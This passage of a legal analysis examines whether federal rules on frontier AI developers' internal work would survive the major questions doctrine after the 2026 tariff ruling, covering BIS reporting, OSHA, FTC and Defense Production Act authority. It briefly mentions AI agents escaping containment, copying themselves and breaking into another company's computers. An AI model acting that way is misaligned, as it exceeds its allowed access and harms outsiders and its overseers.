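Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, saw no need for the doctrine. She counted nine verbs and 11 kinds of transaction in the relevant provision of IEEPA, which combine to give the President 99 possible actions. None of the other 98 raises revenue, so a power to impose tariffs would be the odd one out. Her method does include some common sense about how Congress delegates, and she considers whether Congress has ever granted a similar power. Her objection is that the Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia* and *Nebraska* to override the best reading of a statute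 instead of finding it. (Jackson added that the committee reports on IEEPA showed an intention to let Presidents freeze and control foreign property, and not to tax it.)

Gorsuch accused Kagan of reading other broad statutes generously for years and then applying the doctrine in this case without admitting it. Kagan replied in a footnote that she had not converted to the doctrine. Levin finds Gorsuch's criticism odd, since judges regularly read one broad statute more expansively than another when the contexts differ.

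### The dissenters' view of clarity

Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, accepted the doctrine and agreed that the tariffs were major, but thought IEEPA authorized them clearly enough. President Nixon had imposed a 10 percent tariff on most imports in 1971, and his lawyers defended it under an older statute that also used the words "regulate" and "importation". An appeals court upheld the tariff in 1975, and Congress used the same words in IEEPA in 1977. The Supreme Court had also held unanimously in 1976 that a power to "adjust the imports" of a product allowed President Ford to charge fees on imported oil.

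Kavanaugh also found it strange that, under the majority's decision, the President could use IEEPA to block all imports from China but could not charge a $1 tariff on them.

Roberts answered that one appeals court decision does not give a phrase a settled meaning, and that the statute in the oil case had broader language and expressly mentioned duties. He added that a tariff is not a milder form of embargo, because it raises money for the government. Thomas wrote separately that the Constitution lets Congress delegate its tariff power freely, a view no other justice joined.

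Kavanaugh's dissent shows that a justice can demand clear authorization and still find it in general language. He relied on history, while Gorsuch wanted more specific wording in the statute.

### Which version has five votes?

The opinions leave the justices in these positions:

| Justices | What a major domestic action needs | Foreign affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch | Clear and specific authority | The doctrine may weaken where the President has constitutional power of his own |
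| Roberts | Clear authorization, for reasons he leaves open | No exception for tariffs; other subjects undecided |
| Barrett | The most natural reading, given that Congress usually makes major policy itself | Joined Roberts on tariffs |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Clear authorization, judged by the four considerations | The doctrine does not apply |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | The best ordinary reading | No special rule here or elsewhere |

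In a domestic case, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would require more than the best ordinary reading of the statute. Roberts is the likely fifth vote, because he wrote the majority opinions in *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*, the first of which distinguished the doctrine from routine interpretation. Those five could apply a demanding version of the doctrine without Barrett's vote.

The justices might not agree on how demanding the major questions doctrine should be. Gorsuch found "regulate importation" far too general, while three other justices found it clear. It isn't clear that a majority would require Congress to name the specific power in every major case.

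Barrett's version of the doctrine would need the votes of Roberts and the three liberal justices to win a majority. Kagan's method resembles Barrett's, since both read the text in context and consider how Congress usually delegates. But Kagan dissented in *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*, where Barrett joined the majority, so similar methods would not guarantee the same result.

*Major Questions, Major Drama* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that a majority of the justices remains willing to use the doctrine, though not against every executive action. Levin expects the doctrine to matter less than once seemed likely, partly because he regards Barrett's support for it as nominal at best. For domestic rules, the vote count favors the law firm's view, because the doctrine does not depend on Barrett's vote.

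### Emergencies, foreign affairs and national security

Officials usually defend AI rules as protection against national security threats, so a national security exception to the major questions doctrine could matter a great deal. In the tariff case, the government proposed exceptions for emergency statutes and for foreign affairs.

It argued that Congress writes emergency statutes to give Presidents flexibility. Roberts replied that the Court had already rejected nearly the same argument in *Nebraska*, where the Secretary of Education relied on a pandemic emergency. Emergencies can also last for decades; the first one declared under IEEPA, over the Iranian hostage crisis, was still in effect more than 40 years later. Because a majority joined *Nebraska*, declaring an emergency is unlikely to free an agency from the doctrine.

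The exception for foreign affairs has more support. Kavanaugh argued that the Court had never applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute, and gave two reasons not to start. Courts have long let Congress delegate more freely in that field, so the doctrine has less constitutional concern to address. Congress also tends to write broadly there on purpose, because it expects Presidents to need discretion. He applied the same reasoning to national security and would keep the exception even where an action had significant effects inside the United States.

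He cited two precedents in particular. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Court held that a statute authorizing military force, which did not mention detention, allowed the government to detain an American who had fought with the Taliban. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of settling the hostage crisis, though it acknowledged that no statute specifically authorized him to do so.

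Gorsuch answered that in both cases the President had some constitutional power of his own, as commander in chief or as a maker of international agreements. He said the doctrine may apply with less force when Congress and the President share power over a subject, but applies normally when all the President's power comes from Congress. The government had conceded that this was true of peacetime tariffs. Roberts avoided a general rule by saying that Congress would not give up its tariff power in vague language, "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

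Each side had a fair objection to the other's test. Gorsuch pointed out that the Court had applied the doctrine to rules addressing climate change and COVID-19, though both were global problems. If any action with a foreign policy purpose qualifies as foreign affairs, it is hard to say why those rules did not. Kavanaugh replied that lawyers have never agreed on what counts as the President's "inherent" or "independent" power, so a test based on it would be "jurisprudentially chaotic".

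Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, applies Gorsuch's test to export controls on advanced chips. The President has no constitutional power of his own to stop a private company from selling ordinary commercial technology abroad, so the government would have to rely entirely on the statute. For technology with clear military uses, it could also invoke the President's role as commander in chief. The two categories are difficult to separate because the same chip can have both commercial and military uses.

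Even Kavanaugh's exception might not cover a rule on AI models inside an American company. His examples involve war, foreign claims and foreign goods, and he noted that the tariffs did not apply to goods produced in America. He was also in the majority that blocked OSHA's vaccine rule, so it is evidently not enough for him that a danger is global. An agency would have a better chance if its statute concerned foreign threats and the rule directly addressed one, such as a foreign government stealing model weights.

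### What binds the lower courts

Lower courts must follow the holding that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, along with the textual reasoning that six justices joined. The passages on the major questions doctrine had only three votes and are not an opinion of the Court.

When no rationale has a majority, lower courts usually apply *Marks v. United States* (1977), which treats the narrowest ground taken by the justices who supported the result as controlling. Kavanaugh doubted that the three-justice analysis would control future cases under *Marks*. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson do not accept the major questions doctrine, and the three dissenters would not apply it to foreign affairs, so he counted six votes against using it there. He called the question at least open.

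His count is a reasonable prediction of how the justices would vote, but it is not a holding. Under *Marks*, courts consider only the views of justices who supported the judgment, not those of dissenters. Courts also need *Marks* less here than in most divided cases, because six justices agreed on a textual ground that was enough to decide the dispute. Gorsuch claimed that this shared passage applied the major questions doctrine. Kagan, who joined it, said that it did not, and her express denial would make it hard for a lower court to treat the passage as a majority endorsement of the doctrine.

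*West Virginia* and *Nebraska* remain binding because majorities joined them. A district judge reviewing a major domestic rule must still look for clear congressional authorization, regardless of what Barrett and Kagan wrote in 2026. In a foreign affairs case, the judge may find Roberts's analysis persuasive but does not have to follow it, because only three justices supported it.

The Regulatory Review reported that by July 2026 the government was still working out refunds, and challengers had sued over tariffs that Trump had reimposed under other statutes. Those suits may add little to the major questions doctrine. Most of the other tariff statutes that the justices discussed expressly mention duties or surcharges, so the harder question is likely to be whether the President met the conditions that Congress set.

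## Whether rules on in-house AI work raise a major question

The argument against the four sample rules depends on the assumption that they raise a major question. If they don't, they need only be authorized under the best reading of the agency's statute, which *Loper Bright* requires anyway.

Lawyers disagree about what makes a question major. Leske (2026), a critic of the doctrine, describes two triggers, either of which could be enough: deep economic or political significance, or a transformative expansion of the agency's authority. Gorod, Frazelle and Rowell (2023) argue that significance is never enough by itself and that the agency must also be trying to fundamentally change and expand its own authority. *Biden v. Missouri* favors their view, since the Supreme Court upheld a vaccination rule even though it covered about 10 million health-care workers. If they are right, the importance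 of AI would not by itself make a rule on in-house AI work a major question.

### The case that AI rules are major

Mark and Scher think government approval of AI models obviously raises a major question. They call AI regulation a profound question of political and economic significance, and they find no agency with specific authority over what AI models can do. The Federal Aviation Administration can regulate AI in aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration can regulate it in medical devices, but neither can restrict a general-purpose model before anyone has put it to a particular use. They think Congress would have to make clear in the statute that the agency has the power to license, but would not have to list every policy it wanted.

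Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* warns that the doctrine could obstruct any action on AI by Congress or an agency. That overstates the danger, since Congress can still pass a new statute.

Mark and Scher are quick to conclude that a rule about AI is important because AI is important, but a rule can apply to a huge industry and change little in it.

### The size of the industry and the cost of the rule

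The $100 billion of private AI investment that Mark and Scher cite for 2024 looks small next to companies' spending plans for 2026. Fortune reports in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to about $740 billion, though not all of it is for AI. If the size of the industry determines whether a rule is major, every federal rule on frontier developers is major.

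The Supreme Court has never said whether the size of the industry or the cost of the rule is the figure that counts. Lam (2024), in *Economic Significance in the Major Questions Doctrine*, collected the economic facts that judges mentioned in major questions cases and found both. In the tobacco case, the Court stressed that the industry was a significant part of the American economy. In *West Virginia*, it pointed to billions of dollars in compliance costs. As an appeals court judge in 2017, Brett Kavanaugh listed as factors the money involved for regulated and affected parties, the overall effect on the economy, the number of people affected, and the attention from Congress and the public, but he acknowledged that there was no bright-line test.

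The tobacco case is the best precedent for counting the whole industry's value, but the Court there also reasoned that the FDA's reading of its statute would have required it to ban cigarettes, which put that full value at stake. In the later cases the Court mostly measured what the agency's action would cost or transfer, such as the $430 billion of student debt. That approach makes more sense, because if the whole industry's value counted, a minor change to a form that banks file would be a major question.

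The difference matters a great deal for the sample rules. Suppose ten developers each assign 20 people to the quarterly reports, at $300,000 per person per year. The reporting rule would cost $60 million a year. The Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn new regulations, calls a regulation "major" if its annual effect is $100 million or more. Courts aren't bound by that figure, and the sums in the Supreme Court's major questions cases have been far larger.

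If a developer spends $100 billion a year on computing, and waiting three months for a license wastes 5 percent of that quarter's spending, the license rule would cost the developer $1.25 billion for a single model. Several developers with several models a year could easily lose as much as the companies in *West Virginia* did.

Besides a rule's cost, judges consider what else the agency could do under the same reading of its statute. In the eviction case, the Court asked whether the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could also order free grocery delivery or free high-speed internet. If an agency based the reporting rule on a general power to "protect national security," a judge might similarly ask whether that power would also let it shut down a laboratory. An agency relying on a power to collect information could easily reply that its power does not extend to closing laboratories.

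### Political controversy

AI regulation is controversial. The governor of California vetoed a bill on frontier models in 2024 after opponents said it would stifle innovation, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Members of Congress keep introducing bills on AI.

Controversy over AI does not make every rule about it controversial, though. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that companies and officials have mostly agreed on treating the most advanced models as a separate category. Mark and Scher point out that nobody challenged Biden's order in court before Trump revoked it, even though it included a reporting requirement. A licensing requirement or a limit on research, however, would almost certainly draw lawsuits.

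The dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, shows how this sign can count against a technology regulator. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repeatedly changed its position on whether broadband fell under its stricter rules for telecommunications. In August 2024, Lam reports, a federal appeals court put the FCC's latest order on hold and said that net neutrality was likely a major question. The FCC's long experience with the industry didn't prevent that ruling. But when the same court rejected the order in January 2025, it relied on the ordinary meaning of the statute.

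Judges should be careful about using political controversy to decide whether a question is major, because a rule's opponents could then help trigger the major questions doctrine by protesting loudly.

### New powers and the agency's expertise

Any rule on AI agents under a statute from 1950 or 1970 will apply an old law to a new subject, but the Court has been more suspicious of agencies that claim a new kind of power, as OSHA did with its vaccine rule.

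Agencies have demanded information from companies for generations, and Congress has set a procedure for doing so. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher estimate that approval can take up to 208 days. The reporting rule would apply this familiar power to a new subject. Security requirements are also familiar, at least for companies that handle dangerous materials or sensitive data. A federal limit on how much research a private company may automate would have no close precedent.

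Mark and Scher's best precedent for controlling research is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone discovered it, even in a private laboratory. The Act supports their claim that Congress can regulate research, but it also suggests that Congress does so explicitly when it wants to. It doesn't fully match the research limit, because keeping a result secret is different from restricting the experiments that produce it.

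The Commerce Department has a stronger claim to expertise than most agencies because its staff already test frontier models. However, a commentary in Fortune (2024) warned that federal agencies had limited staff, knowledge and testing facilities for AI. Those limits would affect how well an agency wrote a rule, but judges applying the major questions doctrine mainly ask whether the subject belongs to the agency at all. A department with few AI specialists could still be the natural choice for Congress to give the job to.

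The administration's 2026 National AI Framework would leave AI to existing regulators with sector expertise and create no new rulemaking body, according to *Constitutional Collision* by the law firm MBHB. The firm's example is a consumer finance agency overseeing AI in mortgages. In-house research on general-purpose models belongs to no single sector, so no existing regulator can easily claim it as part of its usual work.

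### What unenacted bills prove

When the Court blocked OSHA's vaccine rule, it observed that Congress had passed significant COVID-19 legislation but had declined to enact anything similar to the mandate, according to JD Supra, a legal publishing site. Opponents of an AI rule would make the same point about the bills now in Congress, arguing that no one would propose a statute to let agencies require licenses for frontier models if agencies could already do so.

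A sponsor who thinks an agency already has the power may still introduce a bill to remove doubt, add penalties or force a reluctant agency to act. Bills also fail because committees run out of time. The AI bills are weaker evidence against agency power than the Senate's vote to disapprove OSHA's vaccine mandate, because Congress has not voted down the SAFE or MONITOR bills. Enacted laws are better evidence than bills that never passed. In the tobacco case, Congress had passed separate statutes on cigarettes that were hard to reconcile with the FDA's claim of authority.

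*Loper Bright* fixes a statute's meaning at enactment, so a bill from 2026 is almost no evidence of what Congress meant in 1950. The Court wrote in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990) that a proposal that never became law is "a particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier statute.

Bills that Congress hasn't passed are better evidence that a question is politically significant than of how to answer it. They can still hurt an agency by helping to persuade a judge that the question is major. But that inference applies only to the power a bill would grant, so a failed licensing bill is poor evidence that agencies lack the power to ask for reports.

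### The case that a reporting rule is ordinary regulation

A rule that only requires information from a handful of companies looks like routine regulation. The final version of California's vetoed bill would have kept the number small by covering only models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations at a cost above $100 million, so that startups would not be covered as computing became cheaper. By contrast, the EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) would have raised the number of one type of permit from about 800 a year to 82,000. The Court objected to the EPA having power over millions of small sources of pollution, including schools and churches.

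Opponents have two decent replies. One is that a few companies can matter enormously, as did the dozens of coal plants at issue in *West Virginia*. The other is that even a dispute over paperwork can raise a major question, as in *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), which the Court later cited as an early major questions case. The FCC had used its power to "modify" the statute's requirements to excuse most long-distance telephone companies from filing their rates. The Court rejected this because filed rates were central to how Congress had chosen to regulate the industry.

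*MCI* shows that a filing duty isn't always trivial. But the FCC in that case was abolishing a central part of its statute, which the reporting rule would not do. A court should treat the reporting rule as ordinary unless the agency claims a much broader power.

### Are research and unsold models more exposed?

In one respect, rules on unreleased models should be less likely to raise a major question than rules on products. They directly affect a few companies and their staff, while a restriction on a popular chatbot could affect much of the public. The number of people affected and the immediate economic effect, both factors on Kavanaugh's list, would be smaller.

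The other signs favor the developers. Extending a statute about products to a company's own laboratory looks like the kind of expansion judges distrust. Research also determines what a company can sell later, so a rule that slowed development of the next model would affect customers even if it never mentioned them.

Whether a rule on AI work raises a major question depends much less on the stage of development than on whether the agency can stop the work. A requirement to report on in-house research does not give the agency that power.

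### Grading the four sample rules

From least to most exposed, the rules rank as follows:

1. **The reporting rule** is probably not major. It costs little and uses a familiar kind of power. The main risk is that the agency bases it on a statute so general that the same reading would let it do almost anything.
2. **The safeguard rule** could go either way. Requiring a developer to lock up its model weights resembles ordinary security regulation. Requiring proof that a model cannot escape control might amount to a ban if nobody knows how to provide such proof. An agency would be safest with specific, achievable tests.
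3. **The license rule** is probably major. The agency could keep any new frontier model out of use inside the company that built it, and the delays could cost billions of dollars.
4. **The research limit** is the most exposed. In *West Virginia*, the Court would not let the EPA decide how much of the country's electricity should come from coal. Here an agency would decide how much AI research machines may do, and with it the pace of a whole industry.

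The order of the last two is debatable. A rule that required only that a person approve each large experiment would cost less than a license. But the agency would be claiming the power to set the limit wherever it chose, and judges would consider that power as well as the mild rule before them.

### A workplace standard on AI agents

If OSHA required developers to isolate and monitor the AI agents their staff use and to keep a way to shut the agents down, opponents would cite *NFIB v. OSHA*. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report* says that case distinguished workplace safety standards from broad public health measures.

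OSHA would have a stronger argument on that point with AI agents than it had with COVID-19. People could catch COVID-19 anywhere, but a dangerous agent in a developer's test environment is there because of the work. The standard would also apply to only a few companies. A court might well decide that the standard raised no major question.

OSHA would still have to show a danger to employees. That would be easy if an AI agent controls robots or mixes chemicals in a laboratory, because a malfunction could injure the people in the room, and OSHA already regulates laboratory chemicals. But if OSHA wants to stop AI agents from breaking into another company's computers, as happened at Hugging Face, the victims are outsiders. The statute protects workers at work, so OSHA would lose on the statute's ordinary meaning, and the judge would not need to apply the major questions doctrine.

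OSHA could justify only part of the standard by the risk to laboratory staff, with protection for outsiders as a side effect. In a 1980 case about benzene, a Supreme Court plurality concluded that OSHA must first find a significant risk to workers. A requirement for an emergency stop on a robot arm would meet that test. A requirement to isolate an agent that only writes code would be much harder to defend, since the agent is unlikely to injure the programmer.

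### An FTC rule on unsafe internal use

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a broader statute, which forbids unfair practices in or affecting commerce. Suppose the FTC declares that letting a powerful model act online without adequate containment is an unfair practice, even if only the developer's staff use the model.

The fate of the FTC's rule on noncompete agreements looks like a bad sign. These agreements stop employees from joining a competitor, and the FTC tried to ban almost all of them. Ferguson (2025) wrote in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the ban would have extinguished 30 million existing contracts and overridden the laws of all 50 states. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside in August 2024. In September 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeal and accept the ruling.

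Opponents had raised the major questions doctrine in that dispute, but the Texas judge ruled mainly on a narrower ground. As Rumberger Kirk's *Our Newest Toothless Tiger* (2025) explains, the judge found that the FTC had no authority to make substantive rules about unfair methods of *competition*. The AI rule would concern unfair *practices*, and a separate section of the FTC's statute expressly allows rules about those. This difference weakens the decision as evidence against the AI rule.

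To use its express power, the FTC must follow demanding procedures. It must show that the practice is prevalent, so the Hugging Face break-in alone would not be enough. Bloomberg Government's *Trump FTC Moves to Stop Defending Worker Noncompete Rule* notes that an appeals court struck down another FTC rule in July 2025, which was meant to make subscriptions easy to cancel. That rule failed because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits that its statute requires for rules with large economic effects.

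The harder problem is injury, because a practice is unfair by statute only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. The injury must also be one that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and it must not be outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company's internal conduct can meet that test. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court let the FTC pursue a hotel chain whose poor internal computer security had allowed hackers to steal guests' payment details, causing the guests losses.

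An AI agent that escapes and steals personal data from another company's customers could injure consumers in much the same way, and those customers could hardly avoid the harm because they may never have heard of the developer. Because the statute covers acts "likely to cause" injury, the FTC could act before anyone suffered a loss if it had good evidence of the danger. A model that runs on an isolated network and only designs experiments injures no consumer, so the FTC could not call its use unfair merely because the research might someday produce something dangerous.

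A containment rule limited to agents with access to outside systems would therefore have a fair chance, but a rule on all internal use would not, and its breadth would also make it look like a major question. In *Privacy Bill Draft May Violate "Major Questions Doctrine"*, NetChoice, a technology industry group, makes a related objection to a proposed privacy law that would give the FTC new rulemaking power. It argues that general authority over unfair practices might not be clear enough for a politically significant subject.

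Even a valid rule might not last. The FTC stopped defending its noncompete ban after control of the agency changed, and the agency now has less independence from the White House. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies like the FTC from being fired by the President (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

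The FTC could also act without a rule. After giving up the noncompete ban, it turned to enforcement against individual companies, according to Paul Weiss' *FTC Shifts Approach to Non-Compete Enforcement*. In a case against one developer over one break-in, the FTC would still have to prove injury to consumers, but the company would find it much harder to argue that the case raised a question of vast national significance.

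## The Defense Production Act and the 2024 proposal to make developers report

A rule that only makes AI developers file reports probably doesn't trigger the major questions doctrine, but the agency still needs a statute whose best reading lets it demand them. On September 11, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers of the largest AI models, citing the Defense Production Act of 1950 as its authority. BIS runs export controls and surveys the industries that supply the military. It never finalized the rule, but no federal agency has come closer to a general rule on unreleased models.

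### What developers would have had to report

Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), either of two activities would have triggered the duty to report:

1. conducting a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations
2. acquiring, developing or possessing a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and connections faster than 300 gigabits per second between its machines

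A cluster at that threshold would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and real clusters run slower. BIS left models trained mainly on biological sequences for a separate survey. Those models had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

Every quarter, a company would have notified BIS of any such activity, including anything it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, with 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-ups. The questions had to cover:

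- current and planned work on training and developing models, and how the company protects that work against sophisticated threats
- who owns and possesses the model weights, and how the company guards them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did in response
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security

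BIS could have added its own topics. In its explanation, it mentioned tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

None of these duties depended on release. A company would have had to disclose a large training run up to six months in advance, before the model existed. Using a finished model internally would not by itself have triggered the duty to report, because both triggers concern training and computing hardware. But nearly every frontier developer would have met one of those triggers, and BIS could then have asked about internal use under the last topic.

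BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all well-resourced technology companies. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. At $150 an hour, that comes to $750,000 a year. The estimate looks low for companies that must answer detailed technical questions every quarter, but even a cost 100 times higher would be $75 million a year.

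### How BIS traced its authority

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect these reports, but BIS still had to trace its authority back to Congress:

1. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act gives the President power to obtain information from companies.
2. In a 2012 order, No. 13603, the President delegated that power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.
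3. In October 2023, Biden's order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require ongoing reports about "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.
4. BIS proposed to add a section on AI to its existing regulations for surveys of the defense industry.

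Only the third step depended on Biden's order. BIS had already used the power once, in January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it thought were developing such models. It also planned to rely on its existing White House paperwork approval for industry surveys, so it would not have had to apply for a new one.

### Reading section 705 after Loper Bright

Section 705 lets the President obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration of" the Act. Congress added that the power includes gathering information for studies of how well American industry can support national defense.

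Even a judge who owed BIS no deference would find much in the statute's wording to support the agency. Congress expressly authorized both regulations and reports, so BIS would not be claiming a new kind of power from vague language. "Appropriate" and "in his discretion" are the kind of words that *Loper Bright* treats as a delegation. A court would therefore probably let BIS choose between quarterly and annual reports, or between computing thresholds, if the agency explained its choice.

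The phrase about enforcing or administering the Act limits what information the government can require. A judge would decide independently what that phrase covers, and the information would have to help the government do something the Act provides for. The Act lets the President put defense orders ahead of other orders, subsidize production the country needs for its defense, and arrange voluntary agreements among companies. It also provides for the review of foreign investments.

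BIS gave four reasons for wanting the reports. It said it needed to know whether to stimulate the development of models for defense suppliers, whether those models were reliable enough for military products, and whether they could withstand cyberattacks. It also wanted to prepare for enemies or terrorists using such models against the United States. The first reason fits the Act easily, since the government can't sensibly subsidize production without knowing what companies already make. The next two fit fairly well, because unreliable or insecure models would weaken the industries that use them.

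The fourth reason is weaker, because whether a model can copy itself has little to do with supply. BIS anticipated this objection, saying the answers would show whether it needed to invest in defenses, and the Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. A court might accept that argument, or it might uphold the notices and most of the questions but reject the open-ended request for "other information".

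Past practice only partly supports BIS's proposal. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, notes that the government has mainly used section 705 for one-time studies of particular industries, including a study of AI in 1994. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, had no end date. But section 705 does not limit reports to a single occasion, and Congress wrote that the power "includes" industry studies, which suggests that it extends beyond them.

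### The objections

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked BIS to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the Act grants emergency powers and that AI is not an emergency. It also objected that the reporting would continue indefinitely and could expose companies' secrets. Mehra, writing for the Mercatus Center, a research group that favors free markets, made a longer legal argument against Biden's order. Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, defended the proposal. The two sides disagree on four points.

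The critics have the weaker case on whether the Act requires an emergency. Bullock finds nothing in the Act that confines it to emergencies and notes that Presidents of both parties have used it in peacetime for decades, for example to supply California with natural gas in 2000 and 2001. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, quotes a passage from the Act about meeting defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency", which is hard to reconcile with the foundation's position. President George H. W. Bush complained in 1992 that peacetime surveys under section 705 would intrude on Americans' lives, which suggests he thought the section allowed them.

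**Is this national defense?** Mehra argues that the Act covers tangible needs such as weapons, energy and medical supplies, while Biden's order was about fraud, discrimination and other social harms. But Mehra takes those harms from the order's general statements of purpose. Courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gives for it, and the reasons BIS gave were almost entirely about the defense industry. Mehra also notes that AI was not in short supply, but this is a weak objection because one purpose of a survey is to find out whether there is a shortage.

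Congress has also broadened the definition of national defense several times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. Presidents have made full use of that definition. In October 2026, President Trump formally found that shortfalls in energy production were a national defense risk (Jeyaretnam 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that the law has become a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy, which may be a good reason for Congress to narrow it. The energy finding gives BIS only limited help, because the statute's definition of national defense names energy but not AI.

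**Would the reports serve the Act, or future regulation?** Mehra's argument is stronger here. *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 appeals court decision, concerned an executive order under another broadly worded statute. Mehra reads it as requiring an order to have a close connection, or "nexus", to the statute's purposes, and suspects that officials wanted the reports mainly to help them design AI regulation later. Bullock defends the proposal but calls it an important first step in regulating frontier models, which a challenger would surely quote. Still, if the reports really would also inform decisions under the Act, their usefulness for later regulation shouldn't make them unlawful.

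Mehra adds that the government must identify specific threats and tie its measures to tangible defense needs. Section 705 contains neither condition, and requiring officials to identify a specific threat first would defeat the purpose of a survey, because they often need the survey to identify the threat.

Mehra thinks the reporting proposal might be a major question, citing compliance costs, possible product delays and the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024. But Mehra had no figure for the costs, and a company that filed its notice could have continued training without waiting for an answer.

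Mehra and Bullock disagree less than they appear to. Mehra thinks courts would probably uphold an order making AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities if the President justified it as a defense against foreign adversaries. On that view, Biden erred mainly in how he justified the demand. BIS had already moved some way toward the justification Mehra prefers.

Bullock also predicted that nobody would sue, because a challenge would probably have to come from a leading developer and none had objected to mandatory reporting itself. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, and OpenAI wanted limits on how BIS could use the information. Other commenters mostly wanted changes to the rule's design. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, criticized the computing thresholds, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the reports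 exempt from public-records requests. The think tank IAPS, in *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, suggested a voluntary channel for employees and outsiders to report concerns.

The companies' silence made a lawsuit less likely, but a judge would give it no weight when interpreting section 705. BIS had the better textual argument for the core of the proposal, which consisted of the notices, the questions about training and security, and the results of tests relevant to defense.

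### From asking questions to stopping work

Section 705 would not support much more than that. A developer that reported keeping its weights on a poorly protected server, with no plans to move them, would have complied fully with the 2024 rule. BIS could warn other agencies or advise the military not to buy the model, but it could not use section 705 to order better security.

Testing is a closer case. BIS asked for the results of red-teaming that a company had conducted, so a company that ran no tests would have had none to report. Ordering it to run new tests would be different, because the company would have to do experiments instead of disclosing what it already knows. The government might argue that section 705 also lets it inspect "premises or property", and that running a model is a way of inspecting it. But the phrase follows a list of books, records and other writings, so a court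 would more easily read it as a power to look at a data center than as a power to experiment on the models running there.

Of the four sample rules, section 705 could support most of the reporting rule, but not the license rule, the research limit or the security duties in the safeguard rule.

Title I of the Act contains the powers that could come closest to stopping a developer's work. The President can require a company to accept and perform defense orders before its other orders, and can allocate materials, services and facilities as "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A large computing cluster is plausibly a facility. If the President allocated one to military work for six months, its owner couldn't use it to train a new model during that time. A priority order for security testing might also require a developer to do that testing before its commercial work.

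The military would have to need the computing or the testing, though. If the President used the allocation power just to keep a cluster idle, a court would probably treat the order as a ban on AI research. The Act is meant to get essential goods and services produced, and its allocation power directs resources toward a defense use. Under Title I, the President must also find that a material is scarce and essential to defense before using that power to control its general distribution in the civilian market.

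The Act's history supports the same conclusion. The Act originally included powers to requisition property and to control prices and wages, but Congress let them expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A President who used allocation to take control of a developer's laboratory would be claiming something close to the expired requisition power.

Even ordinary uses of Title I are legally uncertain. Ward (2025), in *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, finds almost no case law on the Act. Ward, who heads an industrial base division at the Pentagon, worries that weapons makers could use the major questions doctrine to fight orders that put new weapons ahead of existing contracts. Such orders are much closer to the Act's core uses than a halt to AI research would be. Ward treats *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from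 seizing steel mills, as marking the Act's outer limit. The case bears on the Act only indirectly, because Truman's lawyers relied on the President's constitutional powers and not on the Act, but it shows how little power a President has to take over an industry without a statute.

Ward may be too pessimistic about weapons orders. Congress plainly expected the President to reorder military production, and Justice Kavanaugh's view that the major questions doctrine doesn't apply to national security would help the government defend such orders. His view would help much less with a halt, because the judge would first have to find that the Act's text covers one.

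### Is the Act still in force?

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, and there is no sign that BIS took the proposal up again. Developers therefore never had to file the quarterly reports.

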